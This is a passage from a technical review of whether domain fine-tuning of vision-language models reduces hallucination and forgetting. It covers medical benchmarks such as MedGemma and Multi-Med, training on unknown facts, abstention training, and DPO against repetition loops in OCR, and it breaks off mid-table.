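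These results concern two models from 2023 and don't measure what the models would invent in a written report. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that medical training might help more with open-ended tasks. Evidence on LLaVA-Med's free-text answers is limited. Nejati Manzari and colleagues found that models in its series had higher recall than general open models but also hallucinated more.

### How one shared prompt creates a gap

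Earlier papers had reported clear benefits from medical training. Jeong and colleagues examined how those papers made their comparisons, in a study that covered ten text-only models as well as vision-language models. Of the nine papers that introduced the medical models, six compared the new model with its base. Only two made any allowance for the choice of prompt, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

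To see how much the method of comparison mattered, the researchers repeated their comparison with looser rules. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted the one with the higher accuracy as the winner. Without examples in the prompt, the two medical image models won 10 of 16 comparisons instead of 1.

Much of that rise may come from dropping the significance test. When the researchers kept separate prompts but ignored uncertainty, LLaVA-Med's win rate with three examples rose from one in eight to five in eight. Without ties, two equally good models would each win about half the time. If the 16 comparisons were independent coin tosses, a model would win at least 10 about 23% of the time, so even five in eight is weak evidence of an advantage.

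The effect of the prompt alone is clearest in Clinical-Camel-70B, a text-only medical model. When it and its base model, Llama 2, each used the prompt chosen for it, Clinical-Camel won none of the comparisons on medical knowledge questions and lost 36.4%. When Llama 2 used Clinical-Camel's prompt instead, Clinical-Camel won 54.5% and lost none, even with significance testing. On one set of questions, apart from their examples, the prompts chosen for the two models differed mainly in how they marked the words "Question" and "Answer". One put asterisks around each word and an equals sign after it, and the other used hash signs and a colon.

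### MedGemma against Gemma 3

The best evidence that medical training can help comes from MedGemma 4B, which is built on Gemma 3 4B. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* compares the two, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* adds results for newer general models on the same tests. In this table, the X-ray scores are F1 scores averaged over several findings. The other scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

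| Test | Gemma 3 4B (base) | MedGemma 4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 32.6 | 48.1 | 33.5 | 37.0 | 51.2 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | 32.0 | 50.1 | 34.6 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| Tissue samples | 37.1 | 69.8 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 59.1 |
| Skin conditions | 52.5 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 84.0 |
| Retina photographs | 14.4 | 64.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 | 63.4 |

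MedGemma beat its base model by 15 to 51 points. The gains on the two X-ray datasets are the most convincing because Google kept both out of training. Gemma 3 27B, a larger general model, also fell short of MedGemma on CheXpert, scoring only 26.2.

The retina result is harder to interpret because Google trained MedGemma on almost 200,000 images from the same retina collection, and because Gemma 3 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. MedGemma may therefore have learned how that collection grades eye disease as well as how to recognise it. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions that Google also kept out of training, MedGemma scored only slightly higher than Gemma 3 on questions with images (24.4% against 22.3%).

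MedGemma probably gained more than LLaVA-Med because of its data. Google used large collections of clinical images, including 231,483 chest X-ray examples with radiologists' reports, while LLaVA-Med learned from images in published papers. Google also trained the vision encoder. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. Google ran MedGemma with greedy decoding and the other models at their default settings. It tried to help the general models by telling them to act as a medical assistant, but it also optimised the prompts for MedGemma 1.5 by hand, and it warns that changes to prompts sometimes had a significant effect. Jeong and colleagues criticise this kind of imbalance, which means the true gains could be smaller.

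These scores also don't measure hallucination directly. F1 combines fabrications with omissions, and the reports don't separate the two for these tests.

For MedGemma 1.5, Google added yes/no tests on whole CT and MRI scans. Each condition was present in half of the scans used to test for it, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
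| CT scans (% correct) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| MRI scans (% correct) | 51.1 | 51.3 | 64.7 | 55.5 |

Training on single MRI slices gave the first MedGemma almost no advantage on whole scans. MedGemma 1.5 improved after training on scans from the same collection as the test scans, but it was still wrong more than a third of the time.

Google found similar gains on documents. One task was to turn pictures of laboratory reports into structured records. On three collections that also supplied training pages, MedGemma 1.5 had F1 scores of 91, 71 and 64, against 84, 61 and 41 for Gemma 3 4B. On a public set of 14 images that isn't listed in the training data, the scores were 85 and 83. The gap was smaller there, so it's unclear how much MedGemma 1.5 had learned about laboratory reports in general, and 14 images are far too few to settle the question.

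General models are also catching up. When Google released MedGemma in 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on four of the five tests in the first table. Gemini 3 Pro then overtook MedGemma on CheXpert and nearly matched it on retina photographs, although changes to the prompts may explain part of that improvement. The newer Gemini 4 Argon clearly improved on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the lesion tests by Gurram and colleagues.

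MedGemma 1.5 still scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on tissue samples (70.0 against 59.1) and retina photographs (76.8 against 63.4). It also had a higher RadGraph score for chest X-ray reports, 27.2 against 20.8. Google's first report says this metric is sensitive to writing style, and MedGemma's training data included reports from the same hospital collection, so the RadGraph lead may overstate how much better MedGemma read the images.

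### False premises and the wrong base

Cao and Peng tested medical models for hallucination more directly, and the models did badly. Their benchmark, Multi-Med, has 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, tissue samples and ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). A quarter of the questions are ordinary, and another quarter come with an unrelated type of image, such as an ECG with a question about an MRI scan. The other half contain either a hidden false assumption or an openly stated false claim.

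| Model | Ordinary questions (%) | Wrong type of image (%) | False premise (%) | False suggestion (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |
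| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |

Cao and Peng call medical fine-tuning "an illusion of progress". They compared medical models with general models of the same size: LLaVA-Med with LLaVA-1.5, and MedGemma-4B with Qwen3-VL-4B. The general model in each pair did better on every type of image. On tissue samples, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 36 points higher than MedGemma-4B, even though such images made up nearly all of the medical data used to train MedGemma's encoder.

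Neither pair can show what medical training did, because neither matches a medical model with the base model it was trained from. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, MedGemma's base is Gemma 3, which came out about half a year before Qwen3-VL. Jeong and colleagues point out that the original LLaVA-Med comes from the first version of LLaVA, not LLaVA-1.5. Cao and Peng don't say which release of LLaVA-Med they tested.

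Let $S$ be the specialised model's score, $B$ its base model's score and $G$ the score of another general model. Then

$$S - G = (S - B) + (B - G)$$

The score gap between a specialised model and a different general model combines the effect of specialised training with the difference between the specialised model's base and the other general model. MedGemma-4B scored 27.0%, which is 37.2 points below Qwen3-VL-4B's 64.2%. If MedGemma's base model, Gemma 3 4B, would have scored 20%, medical training raised the score by 7 points. If it would have scored 50%, medical training lowered the score by 23 points. Cao and Peng didn't test Gemma 3, so their results fit either case.

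General models can differ greatly from one another. Qwen2-VL-7B has no extra medical training, but it rarely rejected a false premise and scored 24 points lower overall than the smaller, newer Qwen3-VL-4B. MedGemma-27B did no better than MedGemma-4B on ordinary questions, yet it answered 70.0% of the false-premise questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for the smaller model. Medical training therefore doesn't always leave a model unable to reject false premises, though it could still have weakened that ability in MedGemma-4B.

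Most of the gap between MedGemma-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B comes from the misleading questions. The four question types count equally towards the overall score, and ordinary questions account for 3.4 of the 37.2 points, while false premises account for 18.1. A single overall score hides this difference, which matters when deciding how to use the model. A program that sends the same neutral question with every scan would run into this weakness much less often than a doctor who types "How large is the tumour?" when there isn't one.

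Qwen3-VL-4B also led on Multi-Med's ordinary questions, although MedGemma 4B beat it on all five of Google's tests in the first table above. The two evaluations used different images, questions and prompts. Google worked on MedGemma's prompts, while Cao and Peng don't describe theirs. The results are compatible, and they show that neither model is better at medical images in general.

LLaVA-Med's score of 7.5% probably reflects more than hallucination. It answered none of the 250 false-premise questions correctly and only 22.8% of the ordinary ones. A model can score this low by misunderstanding the required answer format. LLaVA-Med did about as well as its base model in most of Jeong and colleagues' comparisons when given a prompt chosen for it, so its medical training is unlikely to explain such a large deficit on ordinary questions.

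Cao and Peng also ranked all ten models on each of the 20 combinations of question and image type. MedGemma-27B's rankings did not differ significantly from those of the three top-ranked general models, which included GPT-4o. With only 20 rankings per model, this doesn't prove that they were equally good.

### The 76.6% and 51.3% figures

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports an even broader advantage for general models. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for seven general models and 51.3% for four medical ones.

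None of the tasks in the Med-HALT benchmark used images. Three of the seven tasks test reasoning: judging a suggested answer that may be wrong, noticing that every option is wrong, and recognising a nonsensical question. The other four test memory of PubMed, a database of medical papers. In one, the model gets a paper's ID number and has to give the title. A model that makes up a title has hallucinated, but this is weak evidence that it would invent a fracture on an X-ray.

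The reasoning tasks are more relevant because a vision-language model also has to reject false claims about an image. But doing that well requires recognising what the image shows, which a text-only test can't measure.

The two groups of models also differed in size and age. The medical group included PMC-LLaMA and two 13-billion-parameter models, MedAlpaca and AlphaCare, all built on Meta's Llama models. The general group included leading commercial models from OpenAI and Google, some trained to reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave hallucination-free answers 87.6% of the time, while MedGemma's rate ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Larger models tend to recall more facts, so the general group would have an advantage on the memory tasks even if medical training had no effect.

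As with Multi-Med, the comparison leaves out the base models. Testing the original Llama models and Gemma 3 on the same questions would have shown whether medical training made the models better or worse. Kim and colleagues also found that some older models, including medical ones, improved when they could search the web or were told to reason step by step, so part of the gap may depend on how people use these models.

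A later review, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), nevertheless applies the two medians to medical imaging, while noting that Med-HALT leans towards language tasks. It adds that medical models did about as well as general ones on conventional accuracy tests (88.7% against 85.2%, not a statistically significant difference), and concludes that the medical models have a specific problem with hallucination. That may be true, and it would fit MedGemma-4B's results on false premises. But if the general models were also newer and had been trained more to reject bad questions, the same pattern would appear even if medical training did no harm. Either way, the review is right to recommend that developers who present a model as resistant to hallucination test it for hallucination, because accuracy scores can miss the problem.

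### Judging the training and choosing a model

Whether training improves a given base model is a separate question from which available model is best to use. A developer deciding whether to fine-tune on a collection of X-rays needs to know $S - B$, the first bracket in the equation above. A hospital choosing between finished models needs to know $S - G$, measured on its own images, regardless of how good the base was.

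The answers can point in opposite directions, as MedGemma 4B's scores show.

| Test | Gain over Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B compared with Gemini 3 Pro | MedGemma 4B compared with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | +15.5 | −18.6 | −3.1 |
| Tissue samples | +32.7 | −22.0 | +10.7 |
| Skin conditions | +19.3 | −31.5 | −12.2 |

Medical training helped considerably on all three tests, but the general model still scored higher on two of them. Conversely, a specialised model can do well because its developers started from a strong base model, even though their training added little.

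A specialised model can also hallucinate less than a leading general one at the task it was built for. The best evidence is that radiologists counted fewer significant false findings in chest X-ray reports by UniRG-CXR than in those by GPT-5. That advantage may not extend to other kinds of image. In tests by Nejati Manzari and colleagues, the chest X-ray model CheXagent did very well on X-rays, but medical models were often much less accurate on a benchmark that mixed several kinds of scan.

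Nearly all of these direct comparisons are medical. There is no satellite equivalent of Multi-Med that compares specialised models with the general models of late 2026. For satellite images, the earlier results for VHM and AdaMLLM suggest that the choice of training questions matters at least as much as the domain.

Cost and privacy may limit a hospital's choice of model before accuracy does. Google estimates that MedGemma 4B needs about a 500th of the computation of the most expensive model in its first comparison, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' images to another company. A hospital with these constraints would realistically choose between MedGemma and another small open model, such as Qwen3-VL-4B, rather than Gemini. It would have to weigh MedGemma's better results on X-rays and tissue samples against its tendency to accept false premises, ideally by testing both models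 on its own scans with questions its doctors ask.

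## How can fine-tuning create new hallucinations?

Fine-tuning can make a model hallucinate more when the training answers contain details that the model can't detect in the image and hasn't already learned. It can also damage the model's existing skills, or leave it with a default answer that depends little on the image. The best-controlled experiments on unfamiliar details used text-only language models, so applying their results to X-rays or satellite pictures is an extrapolation.

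### Learning facts the model didn't know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it worse at recalling old ones. The study used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google language model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

To measure how reliably the model could answer each training question, they asked it with ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They labelled a fact "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They labelled the others "highly known" if the most likely answer was correct with every prompt, "maybe known" if it was correct with only some, and "weakly known" if only a random sample was ever correct.

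They then trained separate copies of the model on equal-sized sets from each group. The test questions didn't overlap with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it knew before fine-tuning. They took the early results when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early (% correct) | All test questions, after 50 passes (% correct) | Highly known questions, after 50 passes (% correct) |
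|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

In the bottom row, the copy trained on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% by the end of training. Long training on unfamiliar facts had made it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

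The effect was close to linear in sets that mixed known and unknown facts. Let $k$ be the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ the same for unknown examples. Test accuracy in percent was roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt the model about as much as learning a known fact helped it. The pattern also held for types of question that weren't in the training set, though with smaller coefficients (3.2 and −3.0). For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company. A possible explanation, from later work cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to give that fact's answer in unrelated contexts.

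Early stopping avoids most of the damage because models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones. When half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model, it scored 43.0% if training stopped early and 38.8% after 50 passes. Removing the unknown facts worked about as well. With either remedy, however, the model never learns most of the new facts, which are often the reason for training on a domain.

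### What a model says when it has to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give an account of where the wrong answers come from. If a model can't connect a training question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Write $U$ for the unfamiliar training examples, $y_i$ for their answers and $\ell$ for the loss. The best guess that ignores the question is

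$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(P, y_i)$$

For ordinary supervised fine-tuning, this is simply the mix of answers found among the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. When tested on unfamiliar questions, each model's answers tended towards the distribution of letters it had seen for unfamiliar questions in training. Both models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

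This would matter for X-rays if it carries over. Suppose a model can't make out small effusions, and 80% of the training images where it struggles come with a report of clear lungs. The model minimises its loss on those images by predicting clear lungs 80% of the time and an effusion 20% of the time, regardless of which patients have one.

Fine-tuning on real domain data can also fail to teach a model new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model got about 80% of the test questions right, but those closely resembled the training questions. The researchers then put 39 function and parameter names from the library through four tests in a row. The model could describe 23 of them, identify 9 from a description, and pick only one from a list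 of similar names. In the last test, it failed to compare that one with an equivalent function elsewhere.

Most of the names the fine-tuned model could describe were like "add_data", where the name makes the meaning fairly clear. It described only three of the 16 names whose meaning was less obvious. This shows that the training taught the model little about the new terms. But the study is small and didn't test the untuned model, so it doesn't show that the training increased hallucination.

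### Details the model can't see

An accurate training caption can still mention something too small or subtle for the model to detect. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) tried removing such details from long, human-written photo captions. They turned each caption into questions and asked the model each one several times. If more than 20% of the answers were wrong, they counted the detail as unknown and had Google's Gemini delete it or make it vaguer, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles".

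They also made a control set by removing details at random. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored by software that compared its captions with the human ones.

| Training captions | Statements contradicting the human caption (%) | Details of the human caption covered (%) | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2 | 33.7 | 109 |
| Unknown details removed | 33.7 | 25.8 | 55 |
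| Random details removed | 34.7 | 23.9 | 55 |

Removing the details the model couldn't detect from the training captions cut contradictions by 13.5 points, but removing random details cut them by 12.5. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from training on shorter, less detailed captions, and very little from choosing which details to remove. The model also described less. In a smaller human evaluation, the share of false statements fell from 33.4% to 17.1%, and coverage fell from 48.1% to 31.8%.

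All three models in the table had been fine-tuned, so the table doesn't show whether the original captions made LLaVA worse. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after fine-tuning it on 2,500 to 10,000 detailed descriptions of photographs, written by the much stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA's F1 score on POPE, the yes/no test for objects, was 85.9. Every fine-tuned version scored lower, and the score kept falling as the amount of data grew. The fine-tuned versions also invented more objects in their descriptions on another benchmark.

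Longer descriptions give a model more chances to invent something, but that can't explain a drop on yes/no questions. Chen and colleagues argue that LLaVA learned to guess at details only the stronger model could see. That is plausible, but training only on descriptions could also have made LLaVA worse at yes/no questions in general. Training it on equally long captions limited to details it could see would have distinguished the two explanations.

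Their remedy is to train the model on its own descriptions instead, after checking them. The check relies on models often being better at judging whether an object is present than at leaving absent objects out of a description. For 500 photographs, the researchers asked LLaVA about each object it had invented and deleted the object from the caption if LLaVA now answered that it was absent. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49% to 36%. They didn't ask about the real objects, so it's unclear how many of those the check would also have deleted. The full method also uses a list of the objects in each training photograph, and many specialised collections have no such list.

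### Reference texts that go beyond the image

Text written by another model can also contain plain errors, as most of ChatGPT's endoscopy reports did before gastroenterologists corrected them. But a model can still improve by training on imperfect text, as the satellite model VHM did with Gemini's captions.

Human experts also write things the image can't show, such as comparisons with an earlier scan. The guessing formula helps explain why the supervised model trained by Banerjee and colleagues mentioned earlier scans about as often as its partly cleaned training reports did. A model that can't see the earlier scan gets the lowest loss by matching that rate.

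Besides using the preference tuning described earlier, developers could give the model the patient's previous scan so that it can check whether a finding is "unchanged". They would then need a previous scan for every report that makes such a comparison.

### Losing earlier abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured it by fine-tuning LLaVA on one of four sets of labelled images and testing it on the others. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other three sets contain photographs of objects in 10 or 100 categories. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout, and in the LoRA versions they trained both the projector and the language model.

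| Training of LLaVA-7B | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | miniImagenet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| LoRA, on CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| Projector only, on CIFAR-10 | 17.1 | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| LoRA, on MNIST | 99.7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

These numbers overstate how much the models forgot. When Zhai and colleagues showed the digit-trained model a photograph of an airplane, it answered "The airplane is 8." GPT-3.5, which scored the answers, marked responses like this wrong. The researchers then rescored each answer by finding the category name closest in meaning to it. On this measure, the digit-trained model got 62% of CIFAR-10 right, compared with 68% before fine-tuning. It could still recognise most of the objects, but it had learned to add a digit to its answers.

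The loss in the other direction persisted under the looser scoring. The LoRA model trained on CIFAR-10 got only 12.8% of the digits right, down from 46.1% and close to the 10% expected from guessing.

A short list of training labels can lead a model to mislabel things that are not on the list. The same model labelled 95% of French bulldogs "dog", which is reasonable, but it also labelled 24% of African hunting dogs "deer". A model tuned on 14 chest findings might likewise report the nearest of the 14 when an image shows something else, though none of these studies tested that.

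Forgetting also happens between medical datasets. Nejati Manzari and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on eye images, then on pathology questions, and tested it on the eye images again. Performance dropped by more than 50% with ordinary LoRA, but by 5% with their routed version, which sends different inputs through different sets of added weights. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, but the added weights can still change the model's answers to any input.

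### Ways to limit forgetting

The simplest remedy is to train less. Training only LLaVA's projector for one pass through CIFAR-10 raised the model's accuracy from 34.5% to 47.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.1% to 34.9% on miniImagenet. Further passes reversed some of these gains. But even the single pass cut accuracy on digits from 57% to 20%, so light training helped only on images similar to those in CIFAR-10.

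Reinforcement training seems to cause less forgetting than supervised training. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual tasks in sequence, comparing supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which rewards a model's better attempts relative to its others. The seven tasks did not include POPE or MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images.

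| Test after all seven tasks | Before training | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology questions (PathVQA) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 62.8 | 55.8 | 74.8 |
| MMMU, with written reasoning | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| POPE, with written reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 |
| POPE, direct answers | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 |

Supervised training made the model worse at judging whether objects were present, mainly when it wrote out its reasoning first. When it answered directly, its score fell by less than a point.

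The drawback of GRPO is that it learned much less about pathology, the most specialised of the seven tasks (top row). Lai and colleagues' explanation for the low forgetting also accounts for this. If all of the model's attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't change the weights. Supervised training changes the weights on every example, including those far beyond the model's ability. GRPO therefore does little damage to old skills, but it can't teach a finding that the model never gets right by chance.

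The comparison is flawed because the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times higher, which may have caused some of the extra forgetting. GRPO isn't automatically safe either. When GRPO training left out the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, the POPE score with written reasoning fell to 74.2.

Another common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. On a 3-billion-parameter model and three tasks, 25% replay reduced the average drop on earlier tasks from 4.4 points to 2.8, compared with 0.4 for GRPO. Final average accuracy was slightly lower with replay (69.9% against 70.5%) because the model had less room to learn the new tasks.

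How much a model forgets may depend more on the source of its training answers than on the training algorithm. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that supervised training also causes less forgetting when it uses answers similar to those a model produces during reinforcement training. The original model is already fairly likely to produce such answers, so learning them requires smaller changes.

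Developers can also adapt a model without changing its weights. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains only a few artificial prompt vectors, which go into the model alongside the user's words. With ten examples per category, this method matched LoRA at locating objects in specialised images. Removing the vectors restores the original model, with no loss of earlier abilities. The test measured detection, not hallucination in written reports, and ten examples are far fewer than a typical medical project would use.

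### A default that ignores the image

Narrow training can also make a model rely less on the image. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned on biomedical, food and satellite data from Cheng and colleagues. Training on that data had improved accuracy in most of the tests described earlier. The study replaced the image in each question with another from the same domain and measured the change in a penalty that is higher when the correct answer is less likely. On general questions, the average penalty rose by 1.05 for the base model. It rose by only 0.73 for the biomedical model, because that model had been relying less on the image.

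On questions from its own domain, however, the satellite model was more sensitive to a swapped image than its base model was. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a tuned model uses the image when the question looks like its training data and otherwise falls back on a default.

To find this default, they compared the internal vectors of the tuned and base models. For an image $x$, they split the difference into two parts:

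$$h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x) = \mu + \nu(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for every image and $\nu(x)$ varies. The difference was about as large for blank images (0.285) and random noise (0.282) as for the correct images (0.265). If fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model reads images, the difference should have been smaller without a meaningful image.

They then subtracted part of $\mu$ while the biomedical model was answering general benchmarks.

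| Benchmark | Base | Biomedical model | With part of $\mu$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 55.0 | 34.7 | 45.7 |
| MMBench | 80.0 | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.8 | 32.3 | 58.0 |
| HallusionBench | 62.3 | 28.2 | 52.3 |

The recovery is good evidence that a constant shift caused much of the damage, because subtracting the shift from the other two domains made things worse. The exact gains are probably a little high because they come from the best of several subtraction strengths on each benchmark. Subtracting too much cut MMStar accuracy to 3%.

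The damage may not all have been hallucination. HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions about images, so if 28.2 is plain accuracy, it is well below what guessing would score. The biomedical model may often have written medical prose instead of answering "yes" or "no", much like the model that called an airplane an 8.

The damage also varied a lot. The food and satellite models lost only 2.5 and 0.8 points on MMStar. In two other model families, biomedical training hardly changed sensitivity to swapped images. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore create a strong default, but it doesn't always.

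Stopping early may not help here as it does with unknown facts, because in a run of 10,000 training steps, nearly all of the drop in sensitivity happened in the first 1,000. Replacing half of the biomedical data with general data reduced the gap in sensitivity only from 0.318 to 0.246. Zeng and colleagues got a much bigger effect by penalising the average shift during training, which made $\mu$ 20 to 64 times smaller and improved predictions on general questions. These measures are indirect, and a count of invented findings would be more convincing.

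Fine-tuning could similarly teach a model to agree with false premises if none of its training questions contain one. This is plausible but unproven. Multi-Med reports results for MedGemma-4B but no score for its base model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the agreement. VHM shows that training on false-premise questions can teach a model to reject them, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to agree.

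### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

If a model falls back on the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples, developers can choose those answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to all unknown training questions with "I don't know". The percentages below, calculated from their results, are shares of all test questions.

| Training set (half unknown facts), stopped early | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
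|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Unknown answers replaced | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The change avoided about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost about 7 correct ones. If a correct answer earns one point, the cautious model scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points. It also degraded less under long training, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

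When "I don't know" replaces answers in the training data, it has to replace the answers to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained one model this way and another with the same number of "I don't know" answers spread at random. The first abstained mostly on unfamiliar questions. The second abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so it declined questions it could have answered.

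Reinforcement learning can teach the same caution. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it learned to abstain, which is the better choice if the chance of being right is below 60%.

Another model usually has to score longer texts, and it can wrongly reward claims it can't check. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the scoring model on text from its own base model. Unfamiliar claims in such text are mostly false, so the scoring model learned to give them low scores. After supervised training, 47% of the claims in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with an ordinary scoring model and 64% with theirs. Answers about obscure subjects became vaguer, but the total number of true facts didn't fall.

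None of these abstention experiments used images, and specialised images add a difficulty. A radiologist can see the small effusion even if the model can't yet. Replacing the radiologist's label with "I can't tell" would prevent a guess, but it would also remove an example that might have taught the model to see the effusion. Before replacing the label, a developer would need to know whether more training could teach the model to see it, which testing the untuned model can't show.

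## Does fine-tuning stop repetition?

Fine-tuning reduces repetition loops most reliably when the training data includes loops as examples of what not to write. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on domain data has mixed effects, and in one model it increased the number of loops fivefold.

The most detailed evidence comes from *DharmaOCR*, an April 2026 paper from the Brazilian company Dharma-AI. The company's researchers counted loops on the same pages before and after each stage of training. They also develop the transcription models the paper recommends, so they have an interest in the outcome.

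### Training on Brazilian Portuguese documents

The researchers assembled 39,680 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, with printed, typed and handwritten text. Three large AI models wrote the reference transcriptions, and people checked a sample of them. Each transcription has separate fields for the header, margin, footer and main text.

The benchmark consists of 496 other pages: 363 from a public text-recognition collection, 83 legal and administrative documents, and 50 handwritten pages. Its quality score is the average of BLEU and character-level similarity to the reference, so a perfect transcription scores 1. An output counts as a loop if it reaches the token limit and contains repeated phrases.

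The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which never penalises a loop directly. It can make a first mistake less likely, but it doesn't train the model to leave a loop that has already started, because the correct text of a normal page never repeats a line fifty times in a row.

The second stage was preference tuning with DPO, which can use a whole looping output as the worse answer in a pair. Let $r(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a transcription $y$, divided by the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives to it. For a better transcription $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ of the same page, the loss is

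$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how much a change in probability counts. DPO minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

When training starts, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the good transcription and divides the probability of the loop by 1,000, the loss falls to 0.38. The loop's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, including those in the fiftieth copy, so DPO does train the model on what to do in the middle of a loop.

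However, this pressure can be weak on each token. Lowering every token's probability by 1% makes a 700-token loop about a thousand times less likely, but the copied token could still be the most likely choice at every step. This may be one reason DPO reduced loops without eliminating them.

To build the pairs, the researchers had four fine-tuned models transcribe 23,726 pages and added the reference transcription as a fifth candidate. A large Qwen model scored the candidates, and the researchers kept 49,170 pairs with a clear difference in quality. They deliberately kept looping outputs as rejected answers.

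### Loops before and after each stage

Each cell shows how many of the 496 pages looped, with the quality score in brackets. Other developers had already trained olmOCR-2 and Nanonets-OCR2 for transcription, starting from Qwen2.5-VL models.

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised, LoRA | Supervised, all weights | All weights, then DPO |
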